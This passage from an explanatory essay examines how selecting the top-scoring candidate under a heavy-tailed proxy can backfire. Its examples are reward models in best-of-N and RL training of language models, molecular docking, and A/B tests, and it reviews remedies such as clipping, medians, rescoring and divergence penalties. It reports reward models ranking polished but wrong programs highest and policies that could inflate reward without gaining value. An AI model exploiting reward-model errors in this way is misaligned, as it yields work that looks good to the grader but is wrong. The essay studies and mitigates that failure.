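In the worst cases, the reward models tend to score incorrect programs above correct ones, which a single large independent error can't explain. With independent error, a correct answer would outscore an incorrect one at least half the time, but Starling-7B scores the correct answer higher only 39% of the time. The harm also starts as soon as there is a second answer to choose from, so it doesn't come from rare outliers.

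Wrong programs ranked among the top four looked more polished than other wrong programs. They were about 13% longer and had three more lines. They were 13 percentage points more likely to have prose outside the code and 13 points less likely to contain examples or assertions. They were also slightly more likely to be valid Python and to define the requested function. Gui and colleagues caution that these are correlations, so they don't establish which features the reward models respond to.

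The failure also depends on which language model wrote the programs. The four programs that the reward model Eurus-7B ranked highest were 13.0 points better than average when Llama 3 8B had written them, but 12.7 points worse when Claude 3 Haiku had. The other five reward models also gave better-than-average results for some language models and worse for others. A reward model can therefore pass a test on one language model's programs and fail on another's. All four language models date from 2024, so the results may not apply to current ones.

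The finding that all the failures are in programming is fairly robust. When Gui and colleagues looked at the top two answers instead of the top four, all six programming pairs stayed negative and one pair in graduate-level science also became negative. With the top eight, Eurus-7B became very slightly positive. To check the method, they also ran a crude rule that rewards long answers, and its top four were worse than average on all five tasks.

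The other 59 pairs are reassuring only up to about 32 answers, since pools of that size can't reveal rarer faults.

### Answers without their questions

In a second experiment, Gui and colleagues examined answers further up the ranking. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, wrote 256 answers to each of 500 competition problems (the MATH-500 set) and each of 1,319 school-level word problems. Four reward models scored every answer twice, once with the question and once without it.

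Only one of the 16 combinations showed a clear decline. When the reward model Tulu-3 8B saw both question and answer, accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at 64 candidates and then stayed nearly level. When it saw only the answer, accuracy peaked at 4 candidates and had fallen by 6.0 percentage points at 256 (95% interval 3.2 to 8.8). The top 1% of answers went from 5.4 points better than average to 3.1 points worse.

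This could have happened because a reward model can't judge an answer without knowing the question, or because removing the question also changed the format. The usual input to a reward model is a conversation in which a user asks and an assistant replies, but in the answer-only condition the answer appeared as the user's message. Gui and colleagues therefore restored the usual format and replaced the question with a note that it had been omitted. The peak moved to 96, and the decline after it was only 0.8 points, too small to distinguish from chance. When they paired answers with the wrong questions instead, the peak was at 16, and the decline of 1.0 points was also indistinguishable from chance.

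So the missing question alone doesn't explain the failure, and the change of format probably contributed. The top answers were worse than average, so the error again depends on value. In the failing condition, the top 1% were shorter than other answers and less likely to have a final result in the box where the marking program looks for it. The program counts an answer with no extractable result as wrong, so the reward model was giving high scores to answers that often could not be marked correct.

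An exact calculation puts the best number of candidates at 3, which corresponds to a turn near the 75th percentile of scores, so the effect was not due to just a few extreme scores. With the question included, the best number is 68 and the turn, if it is real, is near the 98.6th percentile.

### Wider scores for wrong answers

Yano and colleagues used much larger pools of 10,000 answers, one for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. The problems came from mathematics, formal proof and competitive programming. They used six highly ranked reward models to score the answers and simulated best of N by repeatedly drawing N answers from each pool.

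If value is either 0 or 1 and error is independent of it, the scores of correct and incorrect answers have distributions with the same shape and variance, with the correct one shifted upwards. Yano and colleagues compared the two distributions for each reward model on three sets of answers. Correct answers had the higher average score in all 18 comparisons, but incorrect answers had the larger variance in 16. Both patterns appeared in 71% of individual problems. When both hold and scores are normally distributed, selection helps at first and then fails.

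Yet selecting from more answers mostly kept helping. For the four reward models whose accuracy Yano and colleagues tabulate, going from 32 answers to 8,192 raised overall accuracy from between 31% and 33% to between 34% and 39%. Every model improved, though the gains were small for 256 times as many answers.

One reason may be that variance counts low scores as well as high ones, although very low scores never win a contest. On the school-level word problems, the scores of incorrect answers spread further below their typical level than above it for all six reward models. The fits to individual distributions also suggest that skew matters more than heavy tails. For one reward model (Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B), a normal distribution passed a goodness-of-fit test for only 9% of the sets of incorrect answers. Allowing heavier tails with a Student-t distribution didn't help, but allowing skew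 raised the figure to 41%.

Unequal variances are also weaker evidence of dependence than a top group that is worse than average, because a reward model might compress differences among high scores. That would narrow the distribution of scores for correct answers without changing the ranking.

Yano and colleagues also report results for the cases in which selection goes wrong. In these cases, accuracy fell from 16% at 32 answers to 4% at 8,192 with the smallest Skywork model, and from 19% to 6% with a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI. Accuracy peaked between 64 and 512 answers with three of the four reward models, and fell from the start with the fourth. These cases were grouped together because selection fails in them, so a decline is expected, and its size doesn't indicate how common the problem is.

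The figures at 8,192 also depend on very little data per problem. A draw of 8,192 from a pool of 10,000 usually includes one of the few top-scoring answers, so the same few answers rank first in nearly every simulated draw. The accuracy figures don't show whether each of them ranked first because of one large error or because the reward model systematically gives high scores to that kind of answer.

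### A reward model with normal-looking scores

In an earlier study, from 2024, Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores themselves, using two open reward models, one of them Starling-7B. Starling-7B's scores for 16,000 short texts by a Llama chat model looked approximately normal. The other model's scores for random strings of tokens also looked approximately normal, but Starling-7B's scores for random strings were ambiguous. They also searched for strings with exceptionally high scores and found only strings with modest scores. They concluded that the scores were consistent with light tails, which suggests light-tailed error but doesn't prove it.

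Starling-7B also has the worst top four of the reward models in the table above. The two tests used different kinds of text, so the results don't contradict each other. But someone who had seen only the normal-looking scores would have had no warning that picking the program this model scored highest out of 32 was 16.5 points worse than picking one at random.

### Molecules that exploit the scoring function

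Drug discovery comes much closer to the single-big-jump principle. In molecular docking, a program estimates how well each molecule in a virtual library would fit a target protein, and chemists make and test some of the best-scoring ones. The libraries contain molecules that nobody has made but suppliers could make on request. *Modeling the expansion of virtual screening libraries* (Lyu, Irwin and Shoichet, 2023) reports that these libraries grew from 3.5 million readily available molecules in 2016 to more than 29 billion.

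Lyu and colleagues docked between 344 million and about 1.7 billion molecules against each of three receptors. They drew random subsets of increasing size, starting at 100,000, and recorded the top 5,000 scores in each. Scores improved steadily with each tenfold increase in library size. The best score improved faster than the rest, and in the largest libraries a gap opened between it and the others.

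When they inspected these molecules, they found that the leaders had scored well because of faults in the scoring program, not because of an unusually good fit. Against the dopamine D4 receptor, many were bent into strained shapes that a real molecule would resist. Against the sigma-2 receptor, the program penalized some too little for shedding the water around them, while others had hydrogen atoms in the wrong places. In a library of 1.3 billion molecules, more than 98 of the top 100 for sigma-2 had misplaced hydrogen atoms. Beyond the top 100,000, such artefacts almost disappeared.

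Lyu and colleagues distinguish these artefacts from the ordinary inaccuracy of docking, which affects most molecules and is spread throughout the ranking. Suppose that one molecule in 100,000 is an artefact and that artefacts outscore everything else. A library of a million molecules then contains 10 artefacts, which take up a tenth of the top 100, while a library of a billion contains 10,000, more than enough to fill the top 100. Lyu and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations that used a normal distribution for ordinary molecules' scores and a separate distribution for artefacts.

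Each error resembles a single big jump, because a docking score is the sum of several physical terms and one badly wrong term can put a molecule at the top. But the errors are not independent across molecules. Nearly all of the top-ranked sigma-2 molecules shared one fault, so a chemist who understood it in one could recognise it in the others. The faults also differ between targets and are too rare to show up in the small trial runs that usually precede a large screen.

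Showing that these molecules fail to bind requires more than inspection. *Identifying Artifacts from Large Library Docking (2024)* reports a laboratory test on AmpC, a bacterial enzyme that breaks down antibiotics. The researchers rescored high-ranking molecules with other physical methods and flagged those with inconsistent results as likely artefacts. They then made and tested 128 molecules. None of the 39 flagged molecules detectably inhibited the enzyme, but 57% of the other 89 did.

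The blog Practical Fragments (2024) reports that, of the 89 plausible molecules, 51 were active at a fairly high concentration (200 micromolar) and 19 were substantially more potent. In an earlier check on nine targets with known results, the flags were mostly right, but for three targets they included one potent molecule. So an outlying score is strong evidence of an artefact, but not proof.

The result of 0 out of 39 is what we would expect from catastrophic Goodhart, but it can't show whether error depends on value. Few random molecules in a library inhibit any given enzyme, so artefacts would nearly always fail even if they were no worse than random molecules. The result is also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%.

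### Larger libraries still help

Large libraries are still useful despite the artefacts at the very top of the ranking. In *virtual screening validated*, medchemash recounts that a screen of 1.7 billion molecules against AmpC, with 1,521 tested, gave better hit rates and more potent molecules than an earlier screen of 99 million, with 44 tested. This is possible because chemists don't have to test the top-scoring molecules in order. Hundreds of thousands of molecules may have scores good enough to make binding likely, and artefacts are common only among the first few.

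Scores also remain informative among the molecules that chemists choose to test. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* reanalyses 1,293 high-ranking AmpC molecules, of which 247 were real inhibitors. An inhibitor had a better docking score than an inactive molecule in about 76% of pairs. Among the inhibitors, however, the score was only weakly related to potency.

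*Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes*, an earlier version of the same work, reports 205 active and 336 inactive molecules for the dopamine D4 receptor. When each active molecule is paired with each inactive one, the active molecule scores better in about 71% of pairs. In an earlier D4 campaign, researchers had tested about 500 molecules from across the range of scores. Lyu and colleagues describe the hit rate as rising as scores improved, then levelling off. Exponential errors would produce such a plateau, but so would a mixture of better molecules and more artefacts.

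The problem could return as libraries grow. Mailhot, Holland and colleagues (2026) write in *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP* that make-on-demand libraries contain trillions of molecules, and they used a library of 13.2 billion in one of their tests. At one artefact per 100,000 molecules, that library would contain 132,000 artefacts.

### When the most successful are not the most able

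People's success can also be a misleading proxy for their ability. Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu showed in a 2012 model that top performers can be less able than those just below them. *A normative theory of luck* explains that extreme success tends to occur where early success makes later success more likely. There, early luck can outweigh ability, so an extreme result is better evidence of the kind of setting than of the person's ability.

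To calculate the effect in a simplified case, suppose ability is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and each person attempts ten tasks. For half of the people, every task is a fresh trial in which the chance of success equals their ability. For the other half, the first task works the same way, but its result repeats in the remaining nine.

Everyone with nine successes comes from the first half, and their average ability is 0.83. Of those with ten successes, 85% come from the second half, where one lucky start is enough to reach ten. The average ability of everyone with ten successes is 0.71, lower than the average for people with eight.

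This error has no heavy tail, because the number of successes can't exceed ten, and no bias, because expected success equals ability in both halves. The harm comes from mixing precise scores with imprecise ones, as it did when some proposals were reviewed carefully and others carelessly. As with a shock shared by ten terms, each large error has a single cause, the first result, but no single task contributes much more than the others.

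*A normative theory of luck* contrasts this with two older models by James March. In one, competition has already removed everyone but the highly skilled, so the remaining differences in success are mostly due to luck. In the other, intense competition favours people who take excessive risks. In both models, expected ability levels off at high success instead of falling.

Evidence from academics fits the 2012 model only in part. *Decision making and problem solving in organizations*, an editorial, introduces a study in which Liu and Tsay compared how often papers were cited with how academics in a survey rated their merit. The gap between citations and merit was largest at moderately high success, not at the very top. Liu and Tsay's explanation is that well-known or well-connected authors get early attention, which attracts more citations, but weaker papers eventually stop gaining them. The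 highest citation counts required both early attention and quality. Success therefore reinforced itself, but quality limited how many citations a lucky start could bring.

### Online experiments with a few large successes

Extreme results are more often real in a fourth setting, the experiments technology companies run to test changes to a website. They show the new version to a random group of users and the old version to another. Azevedo and colleagues (2020), in *A/B Testing with Fat Tails*, studied such experiments on Microsoft's search engine Bing and concluded that true effects have a heavy tail. Most changes do very little, but a few are far more valuable than the rest.

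The error in a measured effect comes mainly from which users happened to be in each group. Because the effect is averaged over many people, the error is close to normal, so value has the heavier tail. The size of the error can also be estimated from the data.

The following example, which doesn't use Bing's data, shows how much this matters. The error is normal with standard deviation 1, and the true effects have variance 0.27 and follow either a normal distribution or a scaled Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom.

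| Measured effect | Expected true effect if true effects are normal | Expected true effect if true effects are Student-t |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| 6 | 1.3 | 5.2 |

When true effects are heavy-tailed rather than normal, a selector should be more sceptical of a moderately good result and far less sceptical of an extreme one. A result of 2 shrinks by 83% and a result of 6 by only 13%, compared with 79% for both in the normal case.

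As with the medical trials in the Cochrane database, this holds only if sampling is the main source of error. A software fault, such as recording clicks twice for the new version, could also produce an extreme result.

### What a histogram leaves out

The Bing experiments are unusual because the size of the error is known from the design. If the error is normal with a known standard deviation, a heavy tail in the scores must come from the true effects. Reward models and docking programs have no such separate estimate of the error, so a heavy tail in their scores could come from either the true values or the error.

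Gui and colleagues tested whether the scores alone could be used to predict when limiting N helps. They split the questions in each of their 65 pairs into two halves and used one half to predict whether a limit would help on the other. The spread of the top scores did no better than guessing. It ranked a case where a limit helped above one where it didn't 36% of the time, with a 95% interval from 13% to 59%. Comparing the top four answers with the average ranked the cases correctly 98% of the time, and rank accuracy did so 97% of the time, but both require knowing which answers are correct.

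A light tail in the histogram isn't conclusive either, unless value and error are independent. If they depend on each other, large errors can offset very low values. A worthless answer with a very large error may then score only slightly better than good answers, and so win without appearing as an outlier.

### Measuring the winners again

The data that would settle the matter are new measurements of the top candidates. Suppose the second measurement is

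M = V + Y,

where Y is its own error. If Y averages zero among candidates with any given original score, then

E[M | U = s] = E[V | U = s].

Averaging the second measurements at each score therefore gives the expected value at that score, even if individual measurements are imprecise. The next table shows what to expect from candidates with extreme scores under some of the main explanations.

| Explanation | Second measurement of the top candidates |
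|---|---|
| Heavy-tailed error, independent of a bounded value | about the same as for random candidates |
| Large errors concentrated among poor candidates | worse than for random candidates |
| Value with a much heavier tail than error | nearly as extreme as the original score |
| Normal error, independent of value | better than for random candidates, and better still at higher scores |

The selector also needs to measure some random candidates. For AmpC, random molecules almost never work, so 0 successes out of 39 does not suggest that the artefacts were worse than average. A third group, from somewhat lower in the ranking, is often the most useful in practice, because it shows whether expected value has already started to fall and a less extreme candidate would be a better choice.

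Smaller shortfalls take more measurements to detect. If the second measurement only records whether a candidate works, 40 candidates give a success rate with a standard error of at most 8 percentage points, which is just enough to notice a shortfall as large as Starling-7B's. Detecting one as small as Eurus-7B's, at 1.4 points, might take about 5,000 candidates. If value has a heavy tail but extreme successes are rare, a small sample may contain none of them.

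The second measurement must also avoid repeating the first one's errors. Running the same reward model again on the same answer would give the same score. A different reward model that also overrates polished code would give a wrong program another high score, while running the program on test cases would reveal the error. Laboratory tests also have artefacts. As Practical Fragments notes, AmpC is particularly prone to false positives from molecules that clump together, so the researchers checked their ten most potent inhibitors for clumping and detected it in only one.

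A second measurement gives an unbiased estimate only if it plays no part in the choice. If a foundation reviews its top 20 proposals again and funds the one with the best second review, that review becomes part of the proxy score. The winner's second review is likely to contain a favourable error, and the foundation would need a third measurement to estimate that error.

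## Ways to keep one error from deciding the winner

Heavy-tailed error distorts selection when one error is large enough to outweigh everything else in the score. A remedy has to make such errors rarer or smaller, or make the choice depend less on the highest score, and some common adjustments do neither.

### Rescaling and clipping

Best of N uses only the order of the scores, so no rescaling that preserves the order can change the winner.

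Clipping replaces every score above a cap with the cap itself, so all the candidates above the cap tie. If the selector breaks ties at random, each of them is equally likely to win, which can help if the cap is in the right place. In the running example, where value is 0 or 1 and the error is Pareto with index 3, a cap of 2 raises the expected value of the winner among a thousand candidates from 0.59 to 0.89. A cap of 10 leaves it at 0.59, because candidates that score above 10 are hardly better than average. Once a score passes the cap, a larger error gives no further advantage, but any error large enough to lift a candidate past the cap still puts it in the tie.

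Clipping each part of a score before adding the parts keeps a single large error from dominating the total. In the checklist of a hundred items, each item has an independent Pareto error of index 3. The total error exceeds its mean by 43 points about once in 900 proposals, nearly always because of a single item. If no item can contribute more than 5 points of error, an equally large total requires large errors in many items at once, and its probability falls to roughly 1 in 100 million. The caps don't help against a proposal that scores highly because it has more items than the others.

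*MaxIM* (2026), a method for training language models to write summaries, limits each component before combining them. It passes two measures of a summary's information content through an S-shaped function that keeps each between −0.5 and 0.5, then weights and adds the results.

A bounded error can still decide the winner if it is large compared with the differences in value between candidates. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a robot controller that proposes up to 75 short sequences of movements and carries out the one that scores highest in a simulator. The score is the average of a safety score between −1 and 0 and a task score between −1 and 1. They deliberately added faults to the simulator. Across 60 tasks and three kinds of fault, going from 1 candidate to 75 raised the share of tasks completed safely from 43.8%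 to 47.0%, compared with 49.8% for a faultless simulator. On some tasks, more candidates did harm. When the task was handing over a soda, safe completion fell from 50% with 5 candidates to 10% with 75, but they made only ten attempts at each setting and picked this task because it showed the effect.

### What clipping costs when value has a long tail

Capping a component of the score limits the value in it as well as the error. Suppose value has tail index 3.5 and error has index 3, both with minimum 1. If the selector clips the score at 10, the winner's expected value can't exceed 4.2, however many candidates there are. Without the cap, the top scorer among a million candidates has an average value of about 13. As before, most of that average comes from rare successes. The median value is slightly higher among candidates scoring above 10 than among those scoring above 100, so a selector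 who needs one dependable candidate loses nothing by clipping.

Kwa and colleagues give the example of a program that trades shares and is rewarded according to its profit. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, and if the designers clip the profit, the program is penalized no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one. They contrast this with Atari games, where researchers routinely clip changes in the score to between −1 and 1 without ill effects, because the score wasn't exactly what they wanted.

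### Averages and medians

Scoring each candidate several times makes it possible to tell value from error, because value is the same in every score. If k scores have independent errors with tail index a, their average exceeds x when the errors add up to more than kx. By the single-big-jump principle,

Pr(average error > x) ≈ k · T(kx) = T(x) / k^(a−1).

Averaging k scores makes an extreme error k^(a−1) times rarer but leaves the tail index a unchanged, because one huge error still moves the average by 1/k of its size.

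For the median of three errors to exceed x, at least two of them have to exceed it:

Pr(median error > x) ≈ 3 · T(x)².

Squaring the tail function doubles the tail index. The median of five has a large error only when at least three of the five errors are large, so its index is 3a. The table compares the three methods for a = 3. The last column gives the winner's expected value in the running example.

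| Score used | Chance that its error exceeds 10 | Tail index | Best of 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score | 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 0.59 |
| Mean of three | 1 in 9,000 | 3 | about 0.68 |
| Median of three | 3 in a million | 6 | about 0.83 |

These probabilities are leading-order approximations. For the mean, the true probability is closer to 1 in 6,500, because the two ordinary errors also add about 3 points to the sum.

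The median only delays the return to average. Its errors still follow a power law, so with a bounded value the winner's expected value eventually falls back to 0.5 as N grows. The best N is now about ten, which gives an expected value of about 0.95 and takes thirty scorings. With one score per candidate, the best expected value was 0.83, at five candidates. Extra scoring therefore helps here, but most of the benefit disappears if the selector uses it on a thousand candidates.

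Unlike a cap, the median doesn't penalize exceptional value. If V is the value and X₁, X₂ and X₃ are the errors, the median score is V plus the median error, however large V is. If value has tail index 3.5 and error has tail index 3, nearly every extreme single score is due to error. The median error has tail index 6, so nearly every extreme median score is due to value. With averaging, nearly every sufficiently extreme score is still due to error, because the average error still has tail index 3.

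If the errors are normal, the mean of three scores is a better choice than the median. Its error has 0.58 times the standard deviation of a single error, compared with 0.67 times for the median. A selector could also use the lowest of the three scores, which is much too high only if all three errors are large and positive. But then one large negative error is enough to make a good candidate lose.

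### Errors that the scores share

All these figures assume that the three errors are independent. Suppose instead that one large error in ten has a cause that affects all three scores equally, such as a persuasive introduction that misleads every reviewer. The median then exceeds the true value by more than 10 for about one candidate in 10,000, more than thirty times as often as with independent errors, and the mean does so for about one in 5,000. Neither method reduces a shared error, so the median's tail index returns to 3 and adding similar reviewers hardly helps.

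Using several scores therefore helps more when their errors differ. In the docking screens described earlier, nearly all the top-ranked sigma-2 molecules had misplaced hydrogen atoms, and running the same program three times would have repeated that fault each time.

Khattar and colleagues tested a stricter use of the same predictions. Their safety-first rule discards every movement that the simulator predicts to be unsafe and picks the best of the rest by task score. They applied it to decisions for which they had saved all 75 candidates, with noise in the predicted positions of objects. The rule chose an unsafe movement in 95 decisions when given the first 5 candidates and in 161 when given all 75. It could choose these movements only because the simulator had wrongly predicted them to be safe. As Khattar and colleagues point out, no rule that uses only the simulator's predictions can filter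 them out.

### Scoring a shortlist again

Most candidates have no chance of winning, so scoring all of them three times wastes effort. A selector can instead use the first score to pick a shortlist and rescore only the candidates on it.

In the running example, the top 20 of a thousand candidates by first score have an expected value of about 0.69. Many of them made the top 20 because of large first errors, but if the second error is independent, those candidates have no advantage in the second round. Choosing the one with the highest second score gives an expected value of about 0.87, compared with 0.59 when choosing by the first score alone, and requires only 20 extra scorings.

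The second score can also have a huge error, so it is even better to choose at random among the shortlisted candidates whose second score is at least 2 than to pick the one with the highest. Every candidate worth 1 reaches that threshold, and the random choice has an expected value of about 0.95.

Adding the second score to the first would lose much of this gain, because a first error of 11 would still be in the total. When errors are heavy-tailed, it is better to use the first score only to choose the shortlist. If the errors are normal, the first score still carries useful information about the shortlisted candidates, and ignoring it makes the choice worse.

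The laboratory test on AmpC followed a similar plan, using other physical methods for the second score. None of the molecules they flagged inhibited the enzyme. This approach can work even if the second method is no more accurate than docking overall, as long as it doesn't make the same large errors.

### Selecting less hard

Using a smaller N and choosing at random from the top fraction both limit how much selection can favour any kind of candidate. Taking the best of N makes no candidate more than N times as likely to be chosen as in a random draw from all candidates, and choosing at random from the top 1/N makes each candidate in that fraction exactly N times as likely. So in both cases, if a share p of all candidates has some defect, the chance that the chosen one has it is at most Np. For example, if one molecule in 100,000 is an artefact, the best of 100 and a random pick from the top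 1% will each be an artefact at most once in a thousand times.

Unlike most of the results above, this bound holds for any tail and any dependence between error and value. But it also limits the chance of selecting an outstanding candidate. If only one proposal in a million is outstanding, the best of 100 will be outstanding in at most one contest in 10,000. When errors are normal and independent of value, a smaller N lowers the winner's expected value for no benefit.

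Limiting N only where selection goes wrong would be better. Gui and colleagues tried this on their 65 pairs of a task and a reward model, again splitting each pair's questions into two halves. If the four top-scoring answers were worse than average on one half, they chose the value of N, from 1 to 32, that worked best on that half and applied it to the other. Otherwise they kept N at 32. They compared this with a form of soft selection that picks answers at random but gives higher-ranked ones exponentially larger weights. They also set the strength of the weighting on one half and applied it to the other.

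| Gain in correct answers over the best of 32, in percentage points | Cap on N | Soft selection |
|---|---|---|
| Six pairs where the top four were worse than average | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| All 65 pairs | 0.85 | 0.68 |

The 95% interval for the cap's average gain over all 65 pairs is 0.19 to 1.68 points. The average gain of 9.2 points on the six bad pairs adds 0.85 points to the overall average, so the other 59 pairs contributed almost nothing. Soft selection lost about 0.2 points on those 59. The best N was 1 in four of the six bad pairs, so the cap worked mainly by switching off a reward model that did worse than chance. This is useful, but it requires answers already marked as correct or incorrect, and anyone who has those can identify a bad reward model more simply.

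Soft selection also had mixed results with the robots. Khattar and colleagues compared it with choosing the top score at N = 75, with 600 attempts per setting. When the simulated arm responded too weakly to commands, the best setting raised the rate of safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0%. When the arm responded too strongly, the rate rose from 47.8% to 52.2%. With noisy object positions, it rose only from 44.5% to 45.8%, and choosing a movement at random gave 43.8%. The best weighting strength differed between faults, and these comparisons slightly overstate the benefit of soft selection because they use the best of the settings tried.

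Khattar and colleagues also tried fitting new weights for the safety and task scores to saved simulations. On one group of tasks near simulated people, the new weights gave 43 safe completions out of 50, compared with 34 for soft selection with the original weights. But on 57 tasks that they hadn't used for fitting, the results barely changed under one fault and got worse under another.

### Best-of-Tails

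A selector who doesn't know in advance how aggressive to be might let the scores decide. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, proposed a method that does this separately for each question put to a language model. It chooses an answer at random with weights that rise with the score r, which they scale to lie between 0 and 1. The weights lie somewhere between two extremes:

- exponential weights, e^(r/λ), which strongly favour the top score;
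- linear weights, 1 + r/λ, which favour it only mildly.

The constant λ sets the strength of selection. Suppose λ is 0.1 and one answer scores 1 while 999 others score 0. The high scorer wins 96% of the time with exponential weights and about 1% of the time with linear weights. So linear weights keep one huge error from deciding the winner, but a uniquely good answer would lose just as often.

To choose between the extremes, the method uses the highest-scoring √N answers to estimate how densely scores crowd towards the maximum. The more crowded they are, the closer the weights are to linear. Hsu and colleagues call this crowding a heavy tail, but it differs from the property behind the single-big-jump principle. Scores between 0 and 1 can't be heavy-tailed in the usual sense, and a big jump typically shows up as one outlier far above the rest rather than many high scores close together.

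Tests of Best-of-Tails used mathematics and multiple-choice questions, with up to 1,024 answers from small language models. Choosing the answer with the top score eventually reduced accuracy, while accuracy with linear weights stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails reached a higher accuracy than linear weights and avoided the decline seen when choosing the top score.

The method assumes that the shape of the score distribution indicates how far to trust the highest scores. That can't be true in general, because swapping the distributions of value and error leaves the distribution of scores unchanged. In the 65 pairs above, the spread of the top scores also did not predict where a cap would help. Hsu and colleagues call their formula for setting the weights a heuristic and warn that the estimate is noisy with fewer than about 50 answers.

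### Pessimistic selection

Another approach is to subtract a penalty from scores that are likely to be wrong. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of typical answers. The network reproduces unfamiliar answers poorly, and they use its error as the penalty. They then choose the answer with the highest score after subtracting a multiple of the penalty.

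If the penalty grows at least as fast as the error, no answer can win because of a huge error. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in the experiments, in which a 3-billion-parameter language model generated up to 512 answers per question. The penalty was trained only on the school-level word problems.

| Questions | Reward model alone, best N | Reward model alone, N = 512 | With penalty, N = 512 | Penalty alone, N = 512 |
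|---|---|---|---|---|
| School-level word problems | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| Competition mathematics | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

The penalty helped in all three cases. But on the two harder sets, choosing the most typical answer without the reward model worked better than combining the reward model with the penalty. On BIG-Bench Hard, the combination also did worse than the reward model alone did at its best N. Familiarity may have been a proxy for correctness, perhaps partly because familiar answers tended to follow the required format. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the answer that the reward model scored highest out of a thousand was wrong, long-winded and not in the required format, and the penalty moved it to 996th place.

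The method relies on large errors occurring mostly in atypical answers. It would not penalize a wrong answer written in an ordinary style, and it would penalize an excellent answer that is unusual. Like clipping, it can therefore make a selector miss the rare exceptional candidates, which is a drawback when the selector's value lies in finding them. Yu and colleagues prove that the method improves on ordinary best of N by an amount that grows at least as fast as √(ln N), but only under fairly strong conditions and in a simplified setting where value is a linear function of an answer's features.

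### Penalties on distance from the original policy

Developers often use a reward model to train a language model instead of choosing among its answers. Training changes the probability of each answer by an amount that depends on the size of the scores as well as their order, so clipping the final score limits the effect of one large error. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes normalizing the scores within each group of answers and then squashing them to between −1 and 1, so that outliers don't destabilize training. This wouldn't change the winner of a best-of-N contest among the same answers, because it keeps their scores in the same order.

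The usual safeguard is a penalty on the KL divergence between the new policy and the original one. If the original policy assigns probability Q to an answer and the new one assigns it probability P, the KL divergence is the average of ln(P/Q) over answers drawn from the new policy. It is zero if the two policies are identical. Developers hope that a policy close to the original will give answers that the reward model scores reliably.

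Kwa and colleagues proved that this hope fails when scores are heavy-tailed. For any heavy-tailed distribution of scores with a finite mean, another distribution has a mean as high as one likes and a KL divergence from the first as small as one likes. The proof changes only how often scores above a high level t occur:

1. Raise the total probability of scores above t from T(t) to c/t, for some constant c, and scale down the rest to compensate.
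2. Each of these scores exceeds t, so together they add at least about (c/t) · t = c to the mean.
3. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) · ln(1/T(t)). For a heavy tail, ln(1/T(t)) grows more slowly than t along a suitable sequence of levels, so the cost tends to zero while the gain stays at c.

With a tail of x⁻³, c = 10 and t = 1,000, the new policy produces a score above 1,000 once in a hundred answers. This raises the mean score by about 15, with a divergence of 0.15 nats (the unit when logarithms are natural). Raising t to 1,000,000 keeps the gain the same and reduces the divergence to 0.0003 nats. For an exponential tail with mean 1, ln(1/T(t)) equals t, so the divergence tends to c, not zero. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that with light tails, a limit on the divergence also limits the mean.

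This second result implies that if value is light-tailed, a policy with almost no divergence from the original has almost the same expected value, however high its average score. The argument doesn't require error to be independent of value. It also applies to language models, because a model writes its answer one token at a time and the score depends only on the finished text, so any desired mixture of texts has a policy that produces it.

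The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the divergence would both grow during training, in which case value might still rise. They also found no real case. When they searched for texts that Starling-7B scores highly, the best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the original language model had a probability of only about e^(−1,340) of writing it. Producing it once in a hundred answers would raise the average score by only about 0.02 while adding 13 nats of divergence.

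Bounding the score of each answer blocks the construction, since no answer can then add more than the bound. The construction still works if only the average score is bounded. Kwa and colleagues consider a developer who applies an S-shaped function to the average and subtracts the KL divergence. Raising an already high average then gains almost nothing, so the policies that do best on this objective have a very high average score and hardly any divergence, and their value is close to that of the original policy.

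### Why best of N is less exposed

A policy like the theorem's has to make rare answers much more common. In the example with t = 1,000, it multiplies the probability of scores above t by ten million. Best of N can't multiply any answer's probability by more than N, so it would need at least ten million candidates to produce such scores as often. With that many candidates, its KL divergence would be about 15 nats. This is a hundred times that of the theorem's policy, which diverges less because it leaves 99 answers in 100 practically unchanged.

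Zhang and colleagues prove that when scores have stretched exponential tails with shape k, best of N raises the average score by at most a multiple of (ln N)^(1/k). They conclude that best of N avoids the severe form of catastrophic Goodhart that can occur in KL-regularized training.

Their theorem bounds the proxy score, but catastrophic Goodhart, as defined here, concerns value. With stretched exponential error and a bounded value, the winner's expected value still returns to average, but very slowly. The theorem does not cover power-law tails, for which the highest score grows like N^(1/a), faster than any power of ln N.

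An example from the same work shows why a bound on the KL measure still allows the average score to grow. A selector usually picks at random but, with probability c/ln N, takes the candidate with the highest score. As N grows, the information measure based on KL divergence stays bounded, but with k = 1/2 the average score of the chosen candidate grows at least in proportion to ln N, because the occasional maximum is so large.

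Zhang and colleagues suggest replacing KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in probability much more heavily. Rényi divergence of order 2 is the logarithm of the average of P/Q over answers drawn from the new policy. For the policy with t = 1,000, it is 11.5 nats, compared with 0.15 for KL divergence, and it keeps growing as t increases. Their guarantee again covers only stretched exponential and lighter tails. For power laws, the same construction roughly suggests that the order-2 divergence grows with t if the tail index is above 2 but shrinks to zero if the index is below 2, so a heavier tail needs a higher order.

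They tested both penalties while training a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. To create heavy tails artificially, they raised the size of each score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and kept its sign, which would not affect best of N. They evaluated the results with a stronger reward model that was not used in training. Under the KL penalty, the scores from this evaluation model rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the original. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, they usually rose and then levelled off. The experiment can't rule out errors shared by the two reward models.
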